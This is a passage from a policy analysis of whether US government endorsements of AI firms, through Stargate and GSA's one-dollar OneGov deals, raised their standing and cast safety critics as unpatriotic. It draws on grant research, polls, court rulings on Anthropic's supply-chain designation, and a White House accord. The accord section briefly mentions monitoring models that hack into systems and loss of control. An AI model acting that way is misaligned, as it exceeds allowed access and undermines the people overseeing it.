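Few people outside GSA know what its staff tested before listing ChatGPT or Grok. A bank manager or a voter sees only that the government buys from these companies and that Trump invited some of their executives to the White House. The second step of the hypothesis is that seeing this makes them think better of OpenAI. Researchers have studied similar questions for decades, mostly by following small firms that won federal grants and by telling voters which politicians backed a policy. Their results support this step less than one might expect.

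### Self-interest, approval and habit

In *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), Suchman reviewed research on organizations and identified three kinds of legitimacy. An organization has pragmatic legitimacy when people accept it because it benefits them, and moral legitimacy when they judge that it does right. It has cognitive legitimacy when people find it easy to understand and take it for granted, so they never judge it. Reinecke, van Bommel and Spicer trace cognitive legitimacy to the subconscious assumptions people use to place an organization in a familiar category.

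Stargate and OneGov supply examples of each kind of legitimacy. An agency's technology chief who gets a year of ChatGPT for a dollar has a pragmatic reason to welcome OpenAI, and so does an electrician in Abilene who expects years of work on the data centers. Ellison was seeking moral approval when he told the White House audience about personal cancer vaccines. GSA did most for cognitive legitimacy, probably without meaning to, by offering Claude in the same catalog as Adobe's document tools, so that officials who order from it treat a frontier model as ordinary office software.

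Critics need a different argument for each of these people. They can warn the technology chief about what the product will cost after the one-dollar year, and they can answer Ellison with evidence of harm. People who take a product for granted are harder to persuade, because they don't think there is anything to discuss. Approval of one kind doesn't guarantee the others, since an official may find ChatGPT a bargain and still think OpenAI reckless.

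### Certification

The certification effect is the gain a company makes when outsiders take a government award as proof of its quality. The outsiders most likely to do so are investors and business customers, who have to decide whether to trust a company with their money or data. Lerner and Kegler (2000), in *Evaluating the Small Business Innovation Research Program*, explain why an award might help a young firm. Its founders know far more about their technology than investors do, so investors hold back even from good firms. If officials have examined and chosen the firm, investors might rely on the officials' judgment.

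To show that certification works, a researcher has to find that award winners do better than equally good firms that won nothing, and that the award money does not explain the difference. The best-known attempts use the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) program, which Congress authorized in 1982. The program requires federal agencies to reserve part of their outside research budgets for small firms.

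Lerner (1999), in *The Government as Venture Capitalist*, compared SBIR winners with similar firms, 1,435 in all, over a decade. The winners grew significantly faster and were more likely to attract venture capital. To look for certification, Lerner compared industries. An official's approval should matter most in high technology, where a firm's main assets are ideas and outsiders find quality hardest to judge, and the gains were indeed larger there. The gains appeared only in regions with plenty of venture capital, where investors could notice the award. Further awards added nothing, which is compatible with certification, since a firm has to prove itself only once.

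The comparison group is the weak point, because officials may have picked firms that were going to grow anyway. Lerner and Kegler accept that this is hard to rule out, but argue that officials should find it easiest to spot future successes in low-technology industries, where the link between awards and growth was weaker. That reply is clever, but it assumes that officials do find successes easier to spot in those industries.

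Howell got around the problem with confidential records from the Department of Energy, where she was an unpaid employee. Officials there rank the applicants in each competition without knowing how many a separate office will later decide to fund. A typical competition has about ten applicants and one or two winners. Howell explains in NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy* that firms just above and just below the cutoff should be similar, so any later gap between them is probably due to the award.

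*Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014) uses data on 7,436 grant applicants, with rankings from 1995 onward. A first-stage grant of $150,000 raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19% and its chance of earning any revenue from 52% to 63%. Winners also produced about three times as many patents within three years.

Howell then asked why the grants worked. Investors can see which firms won, but not how officials ranked the applicants. If officials were good judges of the qualities investors care about, higher-ranked firms should do better later, even when winners are compared only with other winners and losers only with other losers. She found that rank did not predict success within either group. A rational investor would therefore learn nothing about a firm's quality from its winning a grant.

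She also tested whether cash alone was the reason. Winners could apply for a second grant of $1 million, which should have helped far more than the first if any money would do. Its effect on venture capital was tiny or negative, although her estimates were imprecise. The best-fitting explanation was that firms used the first grant to build and test a prototype, which investors could then assess for themselves. Oscilla Power, a Seattle company that makes wave-powered generators, won its first grant in May 2011 and raised $1.6 million from venture investors that November. Its chief executive told Howell that the test work had helped but that the grant certified nothing. Nearly all of the thirty venture capitalists she interviewed agreed that such grants aren't a certification.

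The published version, *Financing Innovation* (Howell 2017), concludes that certification "likely does not explain the grant effect". The "likely" is warranted because the ranking test shows that investors had no good reason to treat an award as information, but some may have done so anyway, and the interviews are the only direct evidence on that point. Still, her comparison is much tighter than Lerner's. *The causal effects of R&D grants* describes a similar test of a European program modeled on SBIR and also credits the funding over certification.

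### Why a dollar contract is different

Neither result transfers easily to ChatGPT. SBIR winners are small and often unknown. The median firm in Howell's sample was six years old, and many were less than a year old. OpenAI was already famous when GSA listed its product, and a company can test in an afternoon whether ChatGPT can summarize a contract. Venture capital is also an awkward measure of standing, even for small firms. Myers, Lanahan and Johnson (2025) report that SBIR-backed businesses pursue very different strategies from venture-backed ones.

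The supplier bore the cost in the dollar deals. The firms Howell studied received $150,000 and spent it on prototypes, but OpenAI received a dollar per agency and paid for the computing itself. Her main mechanism, funding for prototypes, therefore cannot operate here. If the deal raised OpenAI's standing, it did so through the announcement or through agencies' use of the product. In that respect, a nominal-price deal would be a cleaner test of certification than a grant.

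GSA ran no competition with a cutoff and welcomed similar offers from other companies, so there are no companies that narrowly lost to compare with the winners. The closest cases are xAI and Anthropic. GSA took about six weeks longer to sign xAI than the others, but that gap is too short to measure much. The administration's order against Claude followed a dispute over military use, and some customers may have liked Anthropic better for it.

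Lerner's finding about high-technology firms suggests where a federal listing could matter. An official's approval matters most to people who cannot check for themselves. A bank can test how well ChatGPT drafts letters, but it cannot test whether OpenAI can control its agents, and GSA hardly examined that either. The most plausible form of the certification worry is that buyers wrongly take the listing as evidence of that control, though this remains a conjecture. Researchers could test it by asking corporate buyers what they thought the government had checked.

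Other government offices may be easier to impress. Lerner and Kegler observed that past grants help a company "gain legitimacy" in its field regardless of how the projects turned out, and that some federal programs try to build on other programs' awards. The new OneGov agreements are open to state and local governments, whose purchasing staff may well assume that GSA has already vetted the suppliers for them. If they do, cities that buy through GSA will probably ask suppliers fewer questions than cities that run their own competitions.

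### Association with a national purpose

The partners tied Stargate to the country from the first day. Oracle promised to support the "re-industrialization of the United States" and repeated OpenAI's claim about protecting the national security of America and its allies (Nolan, 2025, *What is the 'Stargate' AI project?*). The partners were addressing the public, and perhaps their own staff. If the association works, people who value the national goal should also value the company more. An experimenter could test this by giving two groups the same description of OpenAI, telling only one group that Trump had praised the company, and comparing their opinions.

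Political scientists have run experiments of this kind on policies. During the 2008 presidential campaign, Nicholson (2012), in *Polarizing Cues*, asked Americans about immigration reform and housing foreclosures. He randomly assigned them to three groups. The first read only a description of the policy, the second also read that Barack Obama supported it, and the third also read that John McCain did. The two candidates had taken the same position, so he could truthfully attach either name.

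In *Polarizing Cues* (American Journal of Political Science, 2014), Nicholson found that reading that a candidate backed a policy did not make the candidate's own party more favorable to it, whether the candidate was McCain or Obama. The other party reacted strongly, with Democrats more likely to oppose a policy if they read that McCain supported it, and Republicans more likely to oppose one that Obama supported. In a further experiment, an endorsement from George W. Bush, then the sitting president, left Republicans unmoved and turned Democrats against the policy.

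If people respond to companies as they did to these policies, Trump's praise would have won OpenAI support from few Republicans and lost it support from some Democrats. Its public support would have fallen overall, although people commonly assume that the two effects cancel out.

It is uncertain whether this extends to companies, though. Many voters in 2008 already had opinions about immigration, while few people in January 2025 probably had firm views on who should build data centers, and a president's word may count for more when people know little. Trump may also have more influence over Republicans than McCain or Bush had. And public opinion may matter less to OpenAI than the opinion of a few hundred investors and officials.

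Nicholson also compared politicians with party labels and found that only the politicians polarized opinion. This suggests that a GSA listing is a safer endorsement than an appearance beside Trump, because most people have no feelings about GSA. OpenAI gave up some of that safety by tying its one-dollar deal to Trump's AI Action Plan. Amodei was more careful and did not name the president.

Other experiments suggest that critics can weaken an endorsement. Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* starts from the view that parties can substantially change their supporters' opinions, which fits poorly with Nicholson's result for candidates. But in three survey experiments, people followed their party significantly less when they also learned that lobbyists or campaign donors were behind its position. Critics of Stargate could similarly describe the ceremony as an exchange of favors,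 and Trump made that easy by saying that many other investors would like the same treatment.

*Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023) describes a large experiment with 24 policy issues and 48 persuasive messages. Some people read a message after learning that their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position, and they were no less open to its argument. If that holds for AI, a safety advocate with a good case can still persuade Republicans who know that Trump backs OpenAI.

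The effect on staff is harder to study from outside. If working on a national project reassures engineers who worry about safety, fewer of them should resign after an event like the Stargate ceremony, and more candidates should accept job offers. But the companies hold those figures and have little reason to publish them.

### Everyday use by public servants

A person who uses a product every working day may stop asking whether it should exist. This habit is the most likely source of cognitive legitimacy, and it matters more than anything an official says. The effect reaches federal employees first, then the people and businesses that deal with them. A taxpayer who learns that a benefits office drafts its letters with ChatGPT may conclude that the technology is ordinary.

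OpenAI encouraged that view in its August 2025 announcement, which listed "analyzing threats to national security" in the same sentence as handling the daily operations of public offices, as if both were routine clerical jobs. OpenAI also called for public servants to help shape how AI is used, which invites them to see themselves as part of the company's work.

Because agencies ordered the tools at different times, researchers could survey staff in offices that got them early and in similar offices that got them late, and compare how worried each group is about AI risks. GSA has counts of access and orders, but these don't measure how regularly staff use the tools. If 28,000 people can open ChatGPT and most never do, their view of OpenAI has changed little.

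Daily use might also make a company seem less legitimate, because staff see the chatbot's mistakes. Someone who has caught it inventing a regulation may trust it less than a colleague who has only read the press release. The administration has also made the tools look less permanent. In February 2026, agencies that had adopted Claude learned that the White House could order them to drop it.

The move to consumption-based pricing has a similar effect. Managers had little reason to review a one-dollar license, but a monthly bill makes someone ask what the tokens were used for. Those questions will mostly be about cost, but critics find it easier to raise safety concerns with an agency that is already reviewing its contract.

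### Access to officials

A company can gain from access to officials even if the public dislikes the company, because it only needs the officials' attention. Regulators are the main audience, and investors may value a company more if regulators seem unlikely to obstruct it.

Son's dealings with Trump show how access develops. In December 2024, he pledged $100 billion at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida home. The January announcement was drawn from that effort, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in The Standard's *SoftBank joins OpenAI and Oracle in US100B AI pact unveiled by Trump*. If that is right, and Trump was wrong to call the Stargate money additional, Son got two presidential announcements for partly the same money.

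Lerner and Kegler describe a similar hazard in grant programs, where past winners build relationships with the officials who choose the next ones. They also cite research suggesting that officials may fund firms that would succeed anyway, to claim the credit. Abilene fits that description, since construction was under way there by the summer of 2024, according to GZERO Media's *What Stargate means for Donald Trump, OpenAI, and Silicon Valley*. In such a case, the politician may gain more standing than the project does.

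Showing that access to officials helps a company would require evidence that they decided sooner or more favorably for companies they knew than for similar companies they didn't. Most of what Trump offered in January 2025, including the emergency declarations on power, isn't such evidence because it was open to the whole industry. The Pike County lease is a better candidate because the Department of Energy leased federal land to a SoftBank affiliate 14 months after Son stood beside Trump. But the affiliate took on cleanup and transmission costs in return, and the department might have accepted those terms from a company it didn't know.

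Anthropic's experience is the clearest evidence that access to government guarantees a company little. Neither its Pentagon contract nor its OneGov deal protected it when it refused the Pentagon's terms.

### What investors did

Share prices are the quickest evidence that an announcement influenced an audience, and several changed a great deal. OpenAI had no listed shares, so only its partners' prices are available. The table shows the closing changes for Wednesday 22 January 2025, the day after the ceremony, as reported in *AI Stocks Jump on Trump's $500 Billion Stargate Announcement* (Hansen, 2025).

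| Company or index | Role in Stargate | Change on 22 January |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | Technology partner | Up nearly 16% |
| SoftBank | Funder | Up nearly 11% |
| Oracle | Funder and technology partner | Up 6.7% |
| Nvidia | Technology partner | Up 4.4% |
| Microsoft | Technology partner | Up 4.1% |
| Morningstar US Market Index | None | Up 0.5% |

Oracle's shares had already risen about 7% on the Tuesday, when reports of the project came out before the market closed (Gallagher 2025, *Stargate Sends Oracle's Valuation Back into Orbit*). They gained about 14% over the two days, recovering most of the 15% they had lost since a disappointing forecast the month before.

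These share gains are poor evidence of legitimacy. Investors learned on the same day that the president approved of the project and that somebody planned to spend $500 billion on chips and buildings. A chipmaker's shares would rise on news of that spending even if Trump had said nothing. Nvidia and Microsoft each gained more than 4% although neither had an executive among the speakers, which suggests that investors were responding to expected orders. Much of Oracle's rise also came before Trump had spoken, though traders knew by then that he was about to.

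Two broader funds that hold AI stocks rose much less that afternoon, by 1.4% and 2.2%, Hansen reported. If investors had mainly been responding to a president who favored AI, the whole industry should have benefited, so they seem to have been buying the named partners in particular. That still doesn't separate the value of being named by the president from the value of the contracts. A fairer test would compare the January gains with how the same companies' shares moved when they announced large deals without a president, such as the 4.5-gigawatt agreement between Oracle and OpenAI in July 2025.

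Professional investors disagreed about how much the government's support added. Dan Ives of the brokerage Wedbush thought the project might reassure investors nervous about the AI boom, according to Nolan. Eric Compton of the research firm Morningstar told Hansen that he had already been fairly confident of 2025 spending before the announcement, and that the announcement gave few assurances about funding. Mark Hackett of the insurer Nationwide called the administration's comments supportive but not a fundamental turning point.

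The headline did not persuade the lenders who later turned OpenAI down, perhaps because they could not get their money out within a week, as traders who buy on a headline can.

### What the companies did with the deals

Both sides used the deals as advertising from the first day. OpenAI's announcement promised public servants "best-in-class AI tools", and GSA used the same praise in its release that day. OpenAI titled its post *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce*, although no agency had to order anything and the offer covered only the executive branch. A reader who skimmed both pages would think the government had chosen ChatGPT for everyone because it was the best.

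This is good evidence that OpenAI thought the association worth publicizing, and companies usually know their customers. It is much weaker evidence that any customer was persuaded, since a company will mention a government client whenever it has one. Better evidence would be a corporate buyer who names federal use as a reason for choosing ChatGPT, or a sales team that wins more business when it mentions federal use.

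In November 2026, Oracle reassured investors about funding, permits and chip deliveries, as one would expect with an audience that focuses on a company's finances.

Another sign would be foreign ministries citing GSA's terms when they negotiate their own, which would show that the American endorsement had influenced other governments. The spread of the Stargate name does not show this, because OpenAI itself took the name to the United Arab Emirates, Britain and Argentina.

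Suppliers, at least, certainly imitated one another. Anthropic matched OpenAI's one-dollar price within a week, and Google undercut both that month. They evidently thought a place on the government's list was worth more than the revenue they gave up. But once all the leading companies have the same federal listing, it no longer helps a buyer choose among them. It mainly separates them from smaller sellers such as Ask Sage, which cannot afford to give its product away.

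## Does the endorsement make safety criticism look unpatriotic?

Even if Stargate and the one-dollar deals raised OpenAI's standing, criticism of the company will look disloyal only to people who also believe something like this:

1. Building frontier AI is a national project.
2. China is America's rival in that project.
3. Anything that delays American companies helps China.
4. Safety critics want measures that would delay American companies.
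5. So safety critics help China.

Critics could help China in this sense without being disloyal. Dockworkers who strike during a trade dispute also help foreign competitors, and few people call them traitors. To call the critics disloyal, an accuser also has to claim that they know whom they are helping, or that they care about something else more than their country.

### Which premises did the endorsements supply?

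The two endorsements mainly strengthened the idea that AI is a national project. Trump introduced Stargate as an American company, OpenAI tied it to national security, and GSA presented ChatGPT in government offices as a sign of American leadership. The Biden administration had already defended its data center order in similar terms.

Trump also named China as a competitor at the Stargate ceremony. But TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* (2024) had already described the China argument as common among technology executives and lobbyists who opposed regulation. Biden had also stressed keeping AI technology away from adversaries like China, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026).

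The claim that delay helps China came mostly from sources other than Stargate and the dollar deals. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, cites Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that regulation could make America lose its lead. In July 2025 the administration titled its AI strategy *Winning the AI Race: America's AI Action Plan*. The first dollar deal followed two weeks later, and OpenAI and GSA both linked it to the plan. The link is weak, since a benefits clerk who drafts letters with ChatGPT does little to help America compete with China.

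This claim is also the easiest to dispute, because it assumes that China would not slow down too and that America's lead is small enough for a few months to matter. Trump himself said in September 2026 that "we're leading by a lot", according to Mint's *Trump tells AI giants to 'self-police'*. A serious accident might also set American companies back further than caution would.

Critics don't always ask for delay. Public Citizen wanted to see Grok's safety tests, and if xAI had already run some, it could have published them without slowing its work.

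### What officials said about critics

The table lists public statements by senior officials who used the China argument or attacked people calling for caution or regulation.

| Date | Speaker | Target | Complaint | Type of charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 January 2025 | Trump | None | China is a competitor in AI | None against critics |
| February 2025 | Vice President JD Vance | Regulators | Too much regulation could kill the industry | Economic harm |
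| October 2025 | Sacks | Anthropic | "Fear-mongering" to win favorable rules | Alarmism and self-interest |
| November 2025 | Trump | State governments | Their rules threaten growth and produce "Woke AI" | Economic harm and ideology |
| 27 February 2026 | Trump | Anthropic | It put its terms of service above the Constitution | Disloyalty |
| 13 September 2026 | Trump | Unnamed "negative forces" | They warn of things that won't happen | Alarmism |
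| 13 September 2026 | Sacks | Altman and Amodei | They fear lawsuits over their products | Self-interest |
| 13 September 2026 | House Speaker Mike Johnson | Hasty regulation by Congress | America would lose the race to China | Harm to national security |
| 14 September 2026 | Trump | Unnamed conspirators | Only China is happy about what they are doing | Disloyalty |

Only Trump accused anyone of disloyalty, when he attacked Anthropic in February 2026 for refusing the Pentagon's terms. He called its people "Leftwing nut jobs" who wanted the military to "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution", according to Reason's *Anthropic Labeled a Supply Chain Risk, Banned from Federal Government Contracts* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth added a jibe about "defective altruism", a pun on effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI risk.

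Trump went further on 14 September, when he wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, said that "the only one that is happy about it is China", and told "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" to beware, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). This is nearly the full patriotic argument, including the step from helping China to treason. He did not identify the people he was accusing, so an advocacy group, an AI company's staff and a town fighting a data center could each wonder whether he meant them.

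Sacks instead accused Anthropic, in October 2025, of pursuing regulatory capture by frightening the public into rules that would hurt smaller rivals. Eleven months later he told Altman and Amodei to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic". But he also wrote that he supported their decision to be responsible if their unreleased models were frightening enough, so he probably did not think slowing down was disloyal.

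Johnson made the China argument without accusing critics of being unpatriotic. He predicted what would happen if Congress rushed into regulation, but he still wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures", according to Associated Press' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. Trump's complaint in November 2025 was about the economy and left-wing bias, and a fellow Republican, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, responded that overriding state laws would amount to a "subsidy to Big Tech", according to Fox News' *Trump calls for federal AI standards, end to state 'patchwork' regulations* (2025).

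The industry has also spent money on making the China argument in elections. Leading the Future is a political fund that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped start in 2025. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the state's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier developers. The fund's leaders said bills like his undermined American competitiveness and national security. In saying so, they criticized the bill and its effects but did not accuse Bores of disloyalty.

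Only Trump's remarks at the Stargate ceremony, among those in the table, concern the venture, and they weren't about critics. News reports do not quote any of the other speakers citing Stargate or OneGov. Federal business comes up once, in the attack on Anthropic, where the company accused of disloyalty was itself a federal supplier.

### What the public thinks

A week after the ceremony, The Economist/YouGov (2025) asked 1,577 adult citizens whether they supported "establishing an initiative to build AI infrastructure across the U.S." In response, 39% supported it, 37% opposed it, and 24% were unsure. The question did not name Stargate or OpenAI, but it came in a list of Trump's early actions and proposals, so some people may have been answering about him. Still, support for the initiative was ten points below Trump's 49% job approval. In the same poll, 64% could not say whether they liked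 Altman.

Other pollsters made people choose between caution and speed. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for slower development, commissioned the June 2024 poll that TIME reported. Fox News asked a similar question in December 2025 and asked about regulation in May 2026 (Fox News, 2026). Napolitan News Service (2026) and Change Research, the polling firm where Swartz works, mentioned the possible consequences of losing to China in their questions.

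| Poll | Sample | Choice | Result | Party split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | 1,040 Americans | A "careful controlled approach" or moving as fast as possible to be first | Large majority for care | 75% of both parties for care |
| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Careful development or rapid advance to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 for care | Republicans likelier to favor speed, but most chose care |
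| Napolitan, March 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Which is riskier: light regulation, or strict rules that might let China lead? | 43% light regulation, 33% strict rules | Light regulation riskier: Republicans 48%, Democrats 42% |
| Change Research, April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Whether to have stricter rules even if China might take the lead | Majority for stricter rules | More Republicans for regulation than against |
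| Fox News, May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | Protecting the public or promoting innovation | 80% to 19% | Public first: Democrats 83%, Republicans 77% |

The wording explains much of the difference between these results. The AI Policy Institute described caution as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists, which few people would oppose. Napolitan described a downside to both options, and caution won a plurality instead of a majority. Even so, only a third of voters in the Napolitan poll accepted the China argument, and Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to call light regulation the bigger risk.

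In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, including 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats. Only 12% thought the country was ahead of China, while 36% thought China was ahead. People who think China is ahead should be the easiest to alarm about delay, yet most voters still choose caution when pollsters make them choose.

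The China argument can change some minds. America's New Majority Project, a political advocacy group, asked people the same question before and after they considered the threat of China leading in AI. The share who wanted policies that let Americans develop AI as fast as possible rose by 14 points, but only to 33%. *UMD survey finds bipartisan support for AI regulation* (RCR Wireless, 2025) reports that most voters in a June 2025 survey for TechNet, an industry group, worried about China pulling ahead. It also reports a University of Maryland survey that found 79% support for government certification of AI, with slightly more support among Republicans than Democrats.

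Legislators have also resisted the argument. In mid-2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's tax and spending bill. Seventeen Republican governors had opposed the moratorium. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) compares the vote with the team's own April survey, in which 58% of Americans, including 54% of Republicans, wanted strict regulation. The vote suggests that the Stargate ceremony five months earlier had not made AI regulation look unpatriotic to Republican senators.

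Data centers are a harder test, because Stargate consists of them. In Gallup's March 2026 survey, seven in ten Americans opposed having an AI data center in their area, according to Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) put opposition at 61% that summer, up 12 points in four months, including 69% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Embold Research polled 2,045 voters in August and found 75% opposed, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026). Trump insulted the judgment of communities that block data centers, telling them they were choosing poverty, but did not question their loyalty.

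The Stargate name has not prevented local opposition to its sites. Residents of Saline, Michigan, rallied in December 2025 against a $7 billion Stargate data center planned on farmland, Common Dreams reported. Much of this opposition concerns land, water and electricity bills, so it is only indirect evidence about safety criticism. But the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which University of Virginia researchers compared data centers with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. The researchers concluded that people judge the other facilities on their pros and cons, but judge a proposed data center by their view of the AI industry. The institute thinks national security will depend on data centers, but most of the public opposes them.

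Closeness to Trump may even count against the companies. In December 2025 the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, commissioned a poll of 1,800 registered voters. Its release, *Majority of Americans Question Trump's Cozy Relationship with Big Tech* (2026), reports that voters thought the administration was too close to Big Tech by two to one. In the full results, *National Tracking Poll #2512120*, 55% had little or no trust in the administration to regulate AI in a way that protects the public, and 36% had at least a fair amount. Those 55% are unlikely to take Trump's word on who is a traitor. The sponsor wanted this result, but a poll by the Associated Press and NORC found something similar. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that two-thirds disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, and 64%,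 including about half of Republicans, thought the technology was developing too fast.

These pollsters asked only about policies, so their polls would not identify people who want strict regulation but consider safety campaigners disloyal, though such people must be rare. Support for caution might also have been higher without the endorsements. Still, the polls make it hard to believe that the endorsements had a large effect on the general public.

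### When the companies asked to slow down

The hypothesis sets the endorsed companies against their critics, but in September 2026 some of the companies joined the critics. Amodei published an essay on 12 September calling for slower development, and Altman and Musk agreed with him the same day. Altman, whom Trump had called the leading expert in his field, rejected the China argument, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" (Associated Press, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails*, 2026).

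Altman and Amodei also responded to the worry about China. Altman wanted the government's help with international coordination, and Amodei called for cooperation between countries. If China slowed down too, an American slowdown would not give it the lead. Chinese President Xi Jinping was due at the White House later that month, so the idea was not far-fetched.

Two days after the essay, Trump posted about traitors. The Associated Press took the post as a reply to Amodei, Altman and Musk. If so, the president aimed his harshest language about disloyalty at the heads of companies that his own government was buying from, and neither Stargate nor the one-dollar deal protected Altman from the suspicion.

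On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia signed for their companies, and Brockman for OpenAI. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign. The accord asks each company for four layers of control, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*:

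- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including whether it hacks into systems unintentionally;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports.

Critics have asked for much of what is in the accord, which covers misuse and loss of control, two risks that GSA's published checks hardly addressed. But nobody can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories agreed to meet regularly to discuss standards that might later become law.

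When someone asked Trump why the rules weren't tougher, he said that the AI chiefs "love" America, according to The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. He had hosted the companies' leaders at the White House, and he offered their patriotism as a reason not to regulate them. This is the closest any official came to what the hypothesis predicts. He did not say that people who want tougher rules love America less, though a listener could take it that way.

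The same event also helps critics. Trump has put his name to a document that calls for outside audits, so officials will find it awkward to treat demands for them as help for China. He had also gone from talking about traitors to talking about love in 15 days, apparently with some of the same people in mind. His judgment of an executive's loyalty seems to depend on whether that executive is currently cooperating with him, so it is a poor guide for anyone else.

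### Anthropic, blacklisted and bought from

The government has both endorsed and punished Anthropic more than any other company. Anthropic held a Pentagon contract and the one-dollar GSA deal when it refused to lift its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 Trump told every agency to stop using its technology, and in early March Hegseth formally designated it a supply-chain risk. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order, supposedly with the same restrictions, according to Reason.

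The designation hurt Anthropic far more visibly than any endorsement had helped it. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears challenges to such designations, accepted evidence of terminated federal contracts, departing business customers and billions of dollars in projected lost revenue, according to Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* (2026). Some of those customers may have concluded that Anthropic was dangerous, but others were probably protecting their own contracts, because Hegseth had announced that military contractors could not do business with it.

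Two courts then disagreed about whether the government was punishing speech. In August a federal court in California struck down one version of the label. It held that the relevant law covers sabotage by an adversary, not a supplier's good-faith enforcement of its contract (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, 2026). It also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

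On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other version of the label by two votes to one and rejected the retaliation claim. The majority reasoned that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motives do not matter under that statute. The court did not find that Anthropic was disloyal, but a customer who sees "national security supply-chain risk" in a headline is unlikely to know that.

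Both sides have since presented their position as patriotic. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and other former security officials argued in October that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). In November a think tank aligned with Trump backed the Pentagon and cited Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI (Foretek, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, 2026). Opponents can use the same tactic against any company that warns about its own products. On 18 November the government asked the full court not to rehear the case.

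Meanwhile, GSA kept buying from Anthropic. The California court's preliminary injunction had blocked Trump's order since April, which probably explains how GSA could list Claude for a dollar that summer. The larger agreement of 27 October came a month after Anthropic lost in the D.C. Circuit. Wilkinson described the company's relations with officials outside the Pentagon as apparently solid.

Federal business did not protect Anthropic from the Pentagon, and its military contract gave Hegseth his leverage. A company that had never sold to the military would have had no such contract to lose. But Hegseth had also threatened to nationalize Anthropic, and he could have made that threat against a company that sold him nothing.

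It is less clear whether federal business disciplined Anthropic. The company says it had agreed to drop every restriction on the Pentagon's use of Claude except the two in dispute, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. That was a real concession to a large customer. But Anthropic kept the last two limits despite serious consequences, and Amodei published his call for a slowdown while the D.C. Circuit was still deciding the company's case. Other suppliers may have kept quiet after seeing what happened to Anthropic, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

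### Where else the rhetoric could come from

People who accused AI critics of disloyalty did not cite the endorsements, with the partial exception of Trump's remark about executives who love America. This suggests that the endorsements were not behind the charge. Critics of endorsed companies also did not clearly face it more often than others. Public Citizen and its allies attacked Grok, which GSA had listed, and by their account OMB never answered. The president accused Anthropic of disloyalty, and apparently also other executives who wanted to slow down.

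The best evidence for the hypothesis is the language the government uses about its suppliers, such as the Pentagon's description of xAI as a "national champion." Anyone who thinks of xAI that way may well see its critics as working against the country. The effect is plausible, but nobody has measured it. It might be strongest among officials and company staff, whom these polls did not examine separately.

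Several other causes would have produced the same rhetoric without any endorsement. Republicans were attacking AI safety rules as left-wing before Trump returned to office. Their July 2024 platform promised to repeal Biden's order because it imposed "radical leftwing ideas" on AI development, as Just Security noted. Trump also had an electoral reason to discredit opponents of data centers, because the centers had become a liability for him before the November 2026 midterms. Investors had money at stake, and technology stocks slipped on the morning of his post about traitors as traders considered a slower buildout.

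Trump, Sacks and Johnson could have made nearly all of these attacks on their critics without Stargate or the dollar deals. The exception is the February 2026 attack on Anthropic, which depended on a federal contract, though with the Pentagon rather than GSA.

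## How have critics responded, and with what result?

OpenAI and its rivals continued to face criticism after the Stargate ceremony. Some critics called the companies' relationship with Trump favoritism. Others fought over land, electricity and permits in places where a president's praise has little influence. Conservatives and AI company employees argued that caution is the patriotic position. Critics won most often on electricity, water and land, so their victories are only indirect evidence about safety.

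### The word "backstop"

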